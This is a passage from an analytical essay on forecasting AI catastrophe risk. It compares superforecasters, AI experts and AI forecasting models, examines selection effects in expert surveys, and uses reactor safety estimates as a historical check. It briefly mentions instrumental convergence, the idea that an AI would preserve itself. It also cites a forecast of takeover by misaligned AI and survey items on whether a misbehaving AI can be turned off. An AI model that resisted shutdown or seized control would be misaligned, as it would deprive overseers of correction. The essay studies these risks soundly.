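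Yet about 70% of the superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts. This shows that people can agree on when powerful AI will arrive and disagree about its effects. The figures don't measure catastrophic risk, because someone can expect mostly good effects and still think a catastrophe has a 5% chance.

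### Two mistakes about AI and biology

Biology is a better test because researchers have asked forecasters about both AI's abilities and the danger that would follow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and a 1.5% chance if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

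Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. By the experts' own reasoning, their mistake about AI's abilities had made their risk estimate about five times too low.

The experts also thought safeguards could remove most of any increase in risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. With protections against misuse built into AI models and a law requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, the estimate fell to 0.4%. So even a forecaster who predicted AI's abilities perfectly would still need to predict how companies and lawmakers would respond.

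A later experiment found an error in the opposite direction. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% in the AI group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

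Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report what 77 forecasters had predicted:

| Success rate | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, were the least accurate. The groups were small, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the groups ranked in the same order in more than three-quarters of the researchers' resampled datasets. This modestly favours superforecasters on a question about AI's practical effects.

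Forecasters had therefore underestimated how well AI would do on a test of knowledge and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the lab. Questions about practical help are closer to the danger itself. Neither error proves that everyone's risk estimates are too low or too high. The trial used models that are now well over a year old, and it tested novices, not trained biologists.

The trial is also a second test of whether accurate forecasters see less risk. The median forecaster put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. (Here an outbreak also counted if it did $1 trillion in damage.) The 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately gave a median of 0.18%. This difference is small compared with the spread in the full sample, where the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. Learning the results brought the forecasters' estimates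 closer together, but the overall median fell only to 0.2%.

### Forecasts with 25 years to come true

Few researchers have checked long-range forecasts. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a study by Fye and colleagues, who judged 38–39% of technology forecasts for the next ten years successful, but only 14% of those for 11 or more years ahead. Some other studies have found greater accuracy. Open Philanthropy has pointed out that old forecasts are often too vague to mark right or wrong, and that the data needed to check them may no longer exist.

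The long-range study by Tetlock and colleagues avoided both problems by asking precise questions and waiting for the outcomes. It offers the best evidence that early accuracy can last. When the specialists forecast which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons, their average Brier score worsened only from about 0.02 for five-year forecasts to 0.05 for 25-year ones. About 12% of the cases in the 25-year set came true, so someone who knew that figure in advance and gave every country a 12% chance would have scored about 0.10, twice as bad as the specialists.

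Across both subjects in the study, people who were more accurate over the first five years also lost accuracy more slowly. On changes to national borders, where specialists had no early advantage, errors grew two and a half times as fast as on nuclear weapons. These results support using a person's short-range record to judge their longer forecasts, at least on the same subject. But the people with the early advantage were specialists in nuclear weapons, and there were few of them: only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997. So the study is better evidence that knowing a subject helps with long-range forecasts than that general forecasting skill does.

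When the specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists, so their advantage did not come from expecting the worst. This counts against the idea that people who study a danger will always raise too many alarms, though AI experts may differ from nuclear ones.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Such an event resembles AI catastrophe more than the spread of nuclear weapons does, because it has not happened since 1945. The figures are averages.

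| Nuclear weapon used within | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No nuclear war happened by 2022, so the specialists scored better for the first two periods. But the groups gave almost the same answer for the 100-year period, so Tetlock and colleagues couldn't use the better forecasters' views to narrow the uncertainty about nuclear war this century, as they had hoped to.

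The specialists' better scores may also be partly luck. If the true risk had been 5% a year, there would still have been a 28% chance of 25 years without a nuclear war. If a war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the others. Tetlock and colleagues warn more generally that people who do best in quiet periods will look worst after a sudden disaster that they had dismissed and others had feared.

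Many people in the study also raised their estimates for longer periods by less than a constant risk would imply. At a constant risk, for example, a 10% chance over five years becomes 41% over 25 years. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament show no obvious sign of this error. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% by 2030 and 2.13% by 2100. A constant rate would give only about 0.1% by 2100, so they expected the danger to grow.

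### How many quiet years would settle it

With enough similar cases, scores would eventually show whether the superforecasters' 0.38% or the AI experts' 3% was closer to the truth. Suppose there were many independent dangers, and each had a 0.38% chance of happening on one view and a 3% chance on the other. Each time a danger failed to happen, the lower view would gain a little support:

(1 − 0.0038) ÷ (1 − 0.03) ≈ 1.027

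A case in which no disaster happens favours the lower estimate of 0.38% over the higher estimate of 3% by only 0.9962 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.027 to 1. It would take about 112 such cases to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1, because 1.027 to the power of 112 is roughly 20. A single disaster would favour the higher estimate by 0.03 ÷ 0.0038, or about 8 to 1.

AI provides only one test case. If someone starts out thinking the two figures are equally likely to be right, and humanity survives to 2100, they should then give the lower figure a 50.7% chance of being right. A researcher could look for 112 comparable cases among earlier technologies, but the two sides don't agree on which technologies are comparable.

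Less extreme probabilities are much easier to test. The superforecasters and experts gave the four AI results average probabilities of roughly 10% and 25%. If a series of independent events were predicted at those two rates, 17 non-events in a row would favour the superforecasters by at least 20 to 1, and four events in a row would do the same for the experts. The biological estimates are much harder to test, because it would take about 250 years without a large human-caused epidemic to favour an annual risk of 0.3% over 1.5% by 20 to 1.

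Tetlock and colleagues suggest replacing the Brier score for such questions with a logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both scores. If one forecaster gives an event a 0.38% chance, another gives it 3%, and it happens, their Brier scores are nearly the same (0.99 and 0.94), but their logarithmic scores are 5.6 and 3.5. The logarithmic score would discourage forecasters from rounding a small risk down to zero, but it can't make up for the lack of events to score.

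More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%. If he does affirm it, the result would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it would barely favour the superforecasters. Even his affirmation would be evidence about AI's abilities, or his opinion of them, and only indirectly about danger.

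### Machines with a superforecaster's score

Anyone who trusts superforecasters because of their short-range scores ought to give similar trust to other forecasters who score as well, and since the summer of 2026 these have included some AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports results from ForecastBench, the institute's test of AI forecasting. Half of the test's questions come from data series such as share prices, and the rest from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

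In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.081 against its 0.101. Extending the trend at that time suggested that AI would draw level around November 2026, but by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

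The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the answers of several models. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap in accuracy at least as large as the one observed would appear by chance about 41% of the time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the institute compared new machines with forecasts superforecasters had made in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome, but the institute acknowledges that its own comparison becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

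Tests elsewhere took longer to show a tie. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a team of top forecasters on the website Metaculus beat a team of the best AI systems in all four quarterly comparisons, the last covering the second quarter of 2025. By November 2026, the blogger Alexander (2026) had reported in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equalled or beat top humans in the Metaculus Cup as well.

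A more serious problem is that forecasters can do well on ForecastBench's market questions by copying the current market price, which the test gives them and which is already a good forecast. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August reliably beat that price, after allowing for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A tie between them on these questions may therefore show only that both are good at not making the market's forecast worse. There is no comparable price for AI catastrophe by 2100, since a trader would have to tie up money for more than 70 years and might not be alive to collect the payout.

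AI forecasters and a human superforecaster have given similar answers to a long-range question. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander describes asking an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch for the chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. It answered 7%. A rival company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. All three may be right, but they could also share the same mistake, and nobody will know before 2040.

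Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. He cites, for example, the 5% chance they gave in the summer of 2026 that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

### What the machines forecast about AI catastrophe

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which regularly asks four leading AI models about catastrophic risks and takes the median of their answers. The table compares the Outlook's first published figures for an AI catastrophe with the human estimates, using each group's median.

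| AI catastrophe by | Superforecasters, 2022 | AI experts, 2022 | AI experts, 2026 | Four AI models, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5% | 12.3% |

The models' estimate is about eight times the superforecasters' for 2050 and about six times for 2100. Short-range accuracy alone would support both the superforecasters' estimate of about 2% by 2100 and the models' estimate of about 12%. The four years between the estimates may explain some of the gap, but the comparison makes it hard to argue that a low estimate is simply the result of skilled forecasting.

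A defender of the superforecasters could reply that machines reach the same scores in a different way, by searching huge amounts of data or staying close to market prices, and that human judgement works better on unfamiliar questions. If so, the score alone doesn't justify trusting someone's estimate for 2100, and the defender would need separate evidence that human judgement justifies that trust. The four models are also not the specialised systems that led ForecastBench in July, which Alexander estimates are about six months ahead of general-purpose models.

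The models' 12.3% is not an independent estimate either. At all three dates, their figures are close to those AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament. Language models learn from published text, which includes the tournament's results and years of argument about them, so a model that had learned to repeat well-known expert estimates would give similar answers. The resemblance doesn't prove copying, since a model could reach similar figures by weighing the arguments. One test would be to train a model without any published risk estimates and ask it the same questions. Until someone does that, the models' agreement with the 2022 experts shouldn't count as independent support for 12%.

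All four models also come from OpenAI or Anthropic. These companies have a commercial interest in how people see AI risk, and they decide how their models discuss it, so training could push the forecasts up or down. The individual forecasts show little sign of a simple company position, though. For 2050, the lowest figure was 1.5%, from Opus 5, made by Anthropic, whose staff issued the best-known warnings of 2026. The highest was 7.5%, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Because the median of the four forecasts was 6%, the other two must both lie between 4.5% and 7.5%. One of them is from Anthropic's Fable 5.1, so its forecast was at least three times that of Opus 5.

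The institute also asks the models how the risk would change if AI improved faster than they expected. When each model assumed a result at the 75th percentile of its own forecast for AI's abilities in March 2027, its estimate of the risk of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4, which would raise the 0.47% to roughly 0.67%. AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress before, so it is useful to check how much another underestimate would matter. But this check relies on the models' ability to answer "what if" questions, and when the institute tested that about a year before Alexander wrote, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary forecasts.

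## How the choice of experts changes the expert estimate

The AI models' forecasts for 2100 were close to the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament, but more than twice the 5% that experts gave the Forecasting Research Institute in 2026. A policymaker who wants to rely on an expert estimate therefore has to choose which group of experts to use.

### How selection moves an average

People who worry about AI are more likely to enter AI safety research, which raises the field's average estimate of the risk. The average among people who build AI can be biased downward, because some people who fear the technology refuse to work on it. However, AI companies also hire worried people for their safety teams.

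People with strong views are also more likely to answer surveys. This can bias an estimate in either direction, since alarmed researchers and irritated sceptics both have a reason to respond. It probably raises estimates overall, because people who think the subject is silly may ignore the invitation. Recruiting through the organisers' own networks also moves the estimate towards the views of people in those networks. In studies of extinction, this usually raises the estimate, because many people who work on the subject have ties to effective altruism.

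A simple example shows how large these effects can be. Suppose half of the people who know about AI put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and the other half put it at 10%, so that their average is 5.5%. If the second half are four times as likely to enter the field, four out of every five people in it will say 10%:

(4 × 10% + 1 × 1%) ÷ 5 = 8.2%

If the worried half are also twice as likely to answer a survey, eight of every nine respondents will say 10% and the average will be 9%. At a company where they are half as likely to take a job, the staff average will be 4%. Medians can be even more sensitive, because the median is 10% as soon as slightly more than half of the respondents say 10%, whether the worried half were four times as likely to enter the field or only 1.1 times.

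Selection has a limit, though. It can't raise the average in this example above 10%, because nobody believes the risk is higher than that.

### When worry comes from study

The experts' defenders can reply that the same pattern would appear if studying the evidence made people worried. Suppose everyone starts at 1%, and four out of five specialists move to 10% after years of work. The field's average is again 8.2%, but in this case the outsiders are still at 1% because they don't know the evidence, so the specialists' estimate deserves more weight.

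A survey of current opinions can't show whether specialists were already worried when they entered the field or became worried by studying it. If researchers knew that worried people were four times as likely to enter, they could correct for this by counting each worried specialist's answer a quarter as much. But if studying the subject had caused the worry, the same correction would discard what the specialists had learned. To find out, researchers need to know what people believed before they began studying the subject, or to assign people at random to study it.

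In its 2023 project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for their estimates before and after they studied AI risk, and the sceptics' estimates hardly changed. This is only weak evidence against the idea that studying the risk makes people more worried, because the sceptics had already heard and rejected many of the arguments in 2022.

### How the tournament found its experts

According to the 2022 tournament's full report, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

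We can work out the most this could have mattered. If 42% of the AI experts had these ties, and every one of them gave a higher estimate than every expert without them, the median of the other 58% would be at the 29th percentile of the whole group. For AI-caused extinction by 2100, the AI experts' 25th percentile was 0.25% and their median was 3%, so the 29th percentile was probably around 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' median of 0.38%.

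In this extreme case, ties to effective altruism would account for the entire eightfold gap, but they would account for none of it if the experts with those ties gave the same range of answers as the others. The 42% also covers experts from all fields, and the share among AI specialists may have been different. Attending a meetup doesn't prove prejudice, since some people go because they have read the arguments and found them convincing.

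The tournament's length may also have affected the expert estimate. Experts willing to commit months to an unusual project may be more open than their colleagues to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone.

### Who answers when everyone is invited

Grace and colleagues invited everyone they could reach who had published at leading AI venues, rather than recruiting through their own networks, but only 15% took part. Paying most participants gave people with no strong opinion a reason to answer, but it can't have removed self-selection completely.

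In the survey's best check for response bias, respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median estimate as the whole group. But this check covers only people who answered, and researchers who ignored the invitation may have given different estimates.

The error could still be large. In one version of the question, 47% of respondents gave extinction or permanent disempowerment a chance of at least 10%. If these people were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share among those invited would be about 31%. If they were four times as likely, it would be 18%, which is still a substantial minority of the field.

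Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raises a different problem, the influence of the people who write the questions. It criticises the survey's framing and points to the effective altruism movement's growing focus on AI. Inviting everyone at a conference doesn't solve this problem, because the organisers still choose the questions.

O'Donovan and colleagues instead asked researchers what worried them most, and few named existential risk. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* explains that the team reached people in more than 90 countries and valued their answers as a guide to how researchers see the risks, rather than as predictions. The team works at a centre for responsible innovation, so its survey may have attracted people who care most about AI's present effects on society.

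The survey by Grace and colleagues is some evidence that the tournament's AI experts were not unusually worried. Its median estimate was 5% for the next 100 years, while the tournament's AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 3%. The survey's figure also covers permanent disempowerment, and most respondents probably spent minutes on a question that the tournament's experts had months to consider. But the survey's respondents were not recruited through effective altruism, and their median was still much closer to the tournament experts' 3% than to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

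### Are sceptical researchers just unfamiliar with the arguments?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether sceptics know less about AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the leading AI conference NeurIPS, and 111 took part. They rated how well they knew several concepts from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would also pursue certain aims, such as preserving itself. They also rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the average ratings for four of them.

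| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People generally overstate AI's catastrophic risks | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Human-level AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and industry staff gave similar answers, and safety researchers were far more worried than either. Unlike the others, they had usually heard of the safety concepts. Across all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract wrongly says that only 21% had heard of it.)

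People who knew AI safety concepts were less likely to be sceptics. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so familiarity explains only about 5% of the variation in opinion. A handful of people may also have produced much of that correlation. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of respondents, and the averages in the table are consistent with only seven of them answering. If those seven rated their familiarity two points higher on the five-point scale than everyone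 else did, and familiarity varied about as much as opinion, their answers alone would produce a correlation of about −0.18.

Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported Field's work, so they had chosen to study AI safety before they took the survey. Field acknowledges that self-selection may have affected the sample and splits the results by profession to reduce the problem. Measuring the correlation among the academics alone would better test whether more knowledgeable experts are more concerned.

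A link between knowing AI safety terms and fearing AI would still leave the direction of cause uncertain. Learning about "instrumental convergence" may make researchers worry, but researchers who already fear AI have more reason to read the literature that uses the term. Field also found that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about some standard machine learning concepts, so a sceptic could use the same survey to argue that worry comes from not knowing how AI works.

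Field included a small experiment that could show cause and effect. Participants read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three warned about AI or technology more broadly, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per text, and the reading took less than five minutes. The experiment shows that a short article doesn't make many researchers worried, but it provides little evidence about the effect of years of study.

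### A broader panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes experts from a wider range of professions than the tournament did. Its 339 experts include 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Twenty of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel's 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Murphy and colleagues designed the panel to collect forecasts every month for three years.

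Including a broad range of experts reduces the influence of any one community, but the organisers still decide who counts as an expert. More than half of the panel's "AI experts" are economists or policy specialists, who may know little about how AI systems work. The policy specialists come from organisations as different as AI Now, which focuses on AI's present harms, and GovAI, which studies the governance of more advanced systems. A panel with more people from one and fewer from the other might well have a different median estimate.

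In the panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about catastrophic risks, using the same threshold for a catastrophe as in 2022. Experts answered first without assuming anything about AI's progress, then for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

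| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | No assumption | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

Both optimists and pessimists wrote that rapid progress would be more dangerous because governments and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt governments to impose protections.

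The scenarios also show how the choice of experts could change the estimate even if experts agreed completely about the dangers. A panel sure that progress would be slow would give 2% by 2100, and a panel sure that it would be rapid would give 10%. An organiser who recruited mainly from companies racing to build human-level AI could therefore get a much higher figure than one who recruited mainly from sceptical university departments.

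The panel didn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so its earlier forecasts can't be combined with these risks. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but the question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, in December 2030, as the closest match to reality. An expert who was certain that 23% would choose it should answer 23%, even if that expert was also certain that those 23% would be wrong. The expected share equals the probability only if the whole panel would agree on the closest scenario, whatever happened. The institute corrected its wording in November 2025, after titotal and other readers pointed out the problem.

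Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) also argues, about the reporting of the fifth wave, that "bullish" misdescribed the superforecasters' views on when AI would beat the institute's forecasting test, and that the full report was more nuanced than the blog post. These disputes are about how the institute described the answers, not the answers themselves. The catastrophe questions in the ninth wave asked for probabilities directly, so the November correction doesn't affect them.

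### Professions or particular people

If experts and superforecasters disagreed in 2022 because of their professions, expert groups from different professions should show a similar gap. The panel's first three waves found little difference between professions. The organisers compared each pair of expert groups on questions about AI's progress and adoption, and 32 of 408 comparisons were statistically significant, when about 20 would be expected by chance. The superforecasters differed from the experts more often. They expected less progress in 26% of forecasts and more in 4%, and the two groups were statistically indistinguishable in the other 69%.

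Those questions were not about danger, and Field's survey suggests that people who agree about the technology can still differ sharply in how much they worry. The large difference in that survey was between safety researchers and everyone else, so the number of safety researchers on a panel probably matters more than the balance between academic and company researchers.

A rough test is to compare the 2022 superforecasters with the 2026 expert panel instead of the 2022 AI experts. The experts' median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 then falls from 5.6 times the superforecasters' median to 2.3 times. For a catastrophe by 2050, it falls from 6.8 times to 2.7 times. If only recruitment had changed between the two panels, the choice of experts in 2022 would explain a large part of the gap, but not all of it.

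The 2022 experts might give different answers today, after four years of rapid progress in AI and growing political attention to its risks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters and experts had both raised their expectations of AI's impact by spring 2026. If the superforecasters' risk estimates have risen too, the remaining gap is smaller than 2.3. The institute's post on the ninth wave doesn't show whether they have, because it gives no catastrophe medians for superforecasters or for separate professions.

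The forecasts for 2030 suggest that recruitment may not explain the whole difference between the two panels. The expert median fell only slightly, from 0.35% in 2022 to 0.3% in 2026, but the second panel was forecasting a period about half as long, so its estimate per year was roughly 1.6 times as high. If the 2026 experts were simply less worried, they should have given a lower annual risk for the near future too. They may instead expect the danger to come sooner and grow less later in the century.

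Recruiting from communities that already feared AI probably raised the 2022 experts' estimates for 2100, but the survey by Grace and colleagues suggests this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A policymaker who wants a single expert figure for AI catastrophe has better reason to start with 5% than with 12%, because it is more recent and comes from a larger group with more varied backgrounds.

### Selection among superforecasters

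Superforecasters were also selected. The tournament scoring used to choose them may favour people who underestimate rare disasters, but some sceptical superforecasters turned down the 2022 tournament, which probably raised its median.

The choice of forecasters matters too. In a forecast published on the Effective Altruism Forum, 13 forecasters from the group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming that no catastrophe of any kind happened before highly capable, strategically aware AI existed. That is about 12 times the tournament superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe. The outcomes are different, since AI could take control without killing a tenth of humanity. But the gap is large enough that it is hard to treat forecasters, like experts, as having a single estimate.

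In the ninth wave, in 2026, superforecasters gave a 70% chance of the smaller harm event (50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) by 2050, compared with the experts' 62% and the public's 35%. This suggests that superforecasters aren't optimistic about everything, so any bias from selection would have to be specific to the largest disasters. That is possible, because tournaments give forecasters plenty of practice with moderately likely events and almost none with global catastrophes.

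Organisers could reduce these doubts by drawing names at random from everyone who has qualified as a superforecaster and paying enough for nearly all of those chosen to take part. The same approach would work for AI researchers. Grace and colleagues have already contacted most of the people who publish at the main conferences, so the harder task is getting answers from the 85% who didn't reply.

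## Insiders' risk estimates for nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle

A random sample of AI researchers would show what the field believes, but not whether people who build a dangerous technology judge its dangers well. Nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle provide some evidence on this, because insiders gave numerical risk estimates for both and enough accidents have happened to check those estimates.

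The first estimate of the risk of a major reactor accident came from a poll of experts. In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that a reactor could kill 3,400 people if it lost its cooling water and its emergency cooling and containment both failed. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that the experts put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

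### Building a probability from parts

In 1972, the AEC asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a proper calculation. About 60 people, including some ten AEC employees, worked on it for three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the project when it replaced the AEC as regulator, and published the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400, in October 1975.

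No US commercial reactor of the type the team studied had melted its fuel, so the team couldn't count past meltdowns. Instead, it used event trees and fault trees to divide a meltdown into smaller failures for which it had data. An event tree starts with one thing going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and works back to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it. The fault trees supply probabilities for the branches of the event tree.

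For example, the team expected a plant to lose its outside electricity supply about once every five years. The backup system that feeds in cooling water would then fail 1.5 times in 10,000, and a fifth of the time the electricity would not return within about an hour. The chance of all three is:

0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006 per year, or about 1 in 170,000

The team defined thousands of such paths and added up the probabilities of the ones that mattered, which gave a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt per reactor-year. It thought its accident probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. The figure covered large water-cooled reactors in the United States, and the team advised against applying it to more than 100 plants or for longer than five to ten years.

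The method can badly understate a risk if one event disables several systems at once, or if the team leaves out a path to an accident. While the study was under way, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through electrical cabling. The team had judged that fires added little to the danger. After the fire, it calculated that such fires added about 20% to the chance of a core melt from all other causes, and left its total unchanged because this was well within its margin of error.

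### The review and the accident

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged the study at book length. The same year, the NRC set up a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis, whose members held a wide range of views on nuclear safety. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues praised the method but could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain only that the team had understated its uncertainty, and they could not say by how much. Their reasons included poor data, faulty statistics and weak treatment of failures with a common cause. The team had also given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as operators had done at Browns Ferry, and this omission would tend to make the estimate too high.

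Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty. In a response quoted by WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, the NRC said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall accident risk as reliable.

In March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident*, nobody suffered injuries or ill health as a result. The NRC's history *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) argues that the accident kept Rasmussen's study from becoming irrelevant, because his team had identified small leaks and operator error as major dangers. The team had calculated that small pipe breaks (half an inch to two inches across) would cause a core melt about seven times as often as large ones. Regulators and critics had argued for years mainly about large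 breaks. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation still didn't reflect the team's finding.

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) attributes the melting in the accident mainly to control-room instruments that didn't let operators diagnose the problem, a cause the team had not considered in its study.

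The fault trees also exposed an easily fixed weakness, which a critic would not have found by arguing only that the official risk was too low. In one of the two plants the team analysed, a pair of valves separated the high-pressure cooling system from pipes built for about a quarter of that pressure. One valve could fail unnoticed, and if the second then broke, radioactive material could escape directly from the plant. This sequence of failures accounted for much of the risk of a very large release. Testing the valves every month would make the sequence about 20 times less likely.

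The Union of Concerned Scientists, which criticized the study, gave no probability of its own, so its accuracy can't be compared with the study's. It was right to distrust the official number, and according to an NRC summary of the Lewis report, the study's staff had sometimes ignored or evaded sound criticism. After Three Mile Island, the Canadian critic Gordon Edwards cited passages from the study in testimony to Ontario legislators. The introduction to those passages published by CCNR, an anti-nuclear group, calls the study flawed and inclined to understate the dangers, but says much of it is "illuminating and important".

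The electricity industry also tried to correct the study's estimate. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, which defends reviews by the industry's research institute, concluded that the estimate was probably 12 times too high and could not be as much as four times too low.

### What 15,000 reactor-years showed

Benjamin and colleagues compared the study's figure with the worldwide record up to 2014. They counted Fukushima as one accident, although three reactors melted down there. The last row counts each reactor separately, as the study's figure does.

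| Figure | Reactors covered | Chance of a core melt per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | Large US water-cooled reactors | 1 in 20,000 |
| Two accidents in the first 4,000 reactor-years | Commercial reactors worldwide | 1 in 2,000 |
| Three accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years | Commercial reactors worldwide | 1 in 5,000 |
| Five melted reactors in about 15,000 reactor-years | Commercial reactors worldwide | 1 in 3,000 |

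Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the real risk in 1975 was four to ten times the study's estimate. The upper figure is less certain, because a period that ends soon after an accident makes accidents look frequent. The worldwide figures also include Chernobyl, whose Soviet design was very different from that of the plants Rasmussen's team examined.

Three Mile Island is still the only core melt at a large water-cooled commercial reactor in the United States. About 100 reactors running for some 45 years gives 4,500 reactor-years. If the study's figure were right, the chance of at least one core melt in that time would be roughly 20%, so the US record alone can't refute it. The plants also changed after the accident, partly because of what engineers learned from it.

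The worldwide record mostly supports Lewis and colleagues. A rate of 1 in 5,000 falls just inside the study's range, and the other two fall outside it. Benjamin and colleagues add that only Fukushima resulted from a kind of failure analysts had already recognised. One such accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the study's 1 in 20,000, so on this reading the team estimated the dangers it knew about fairly well, and its error was to leave others out. This reading depends on classifying the accidents after they happened, and Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that some people would call Fukushima an underappreciated risk too. But the NRC also found in a later study that experience had revealed types of failure that were less well recognised in 1975, as well as new ways to recover from an accident.

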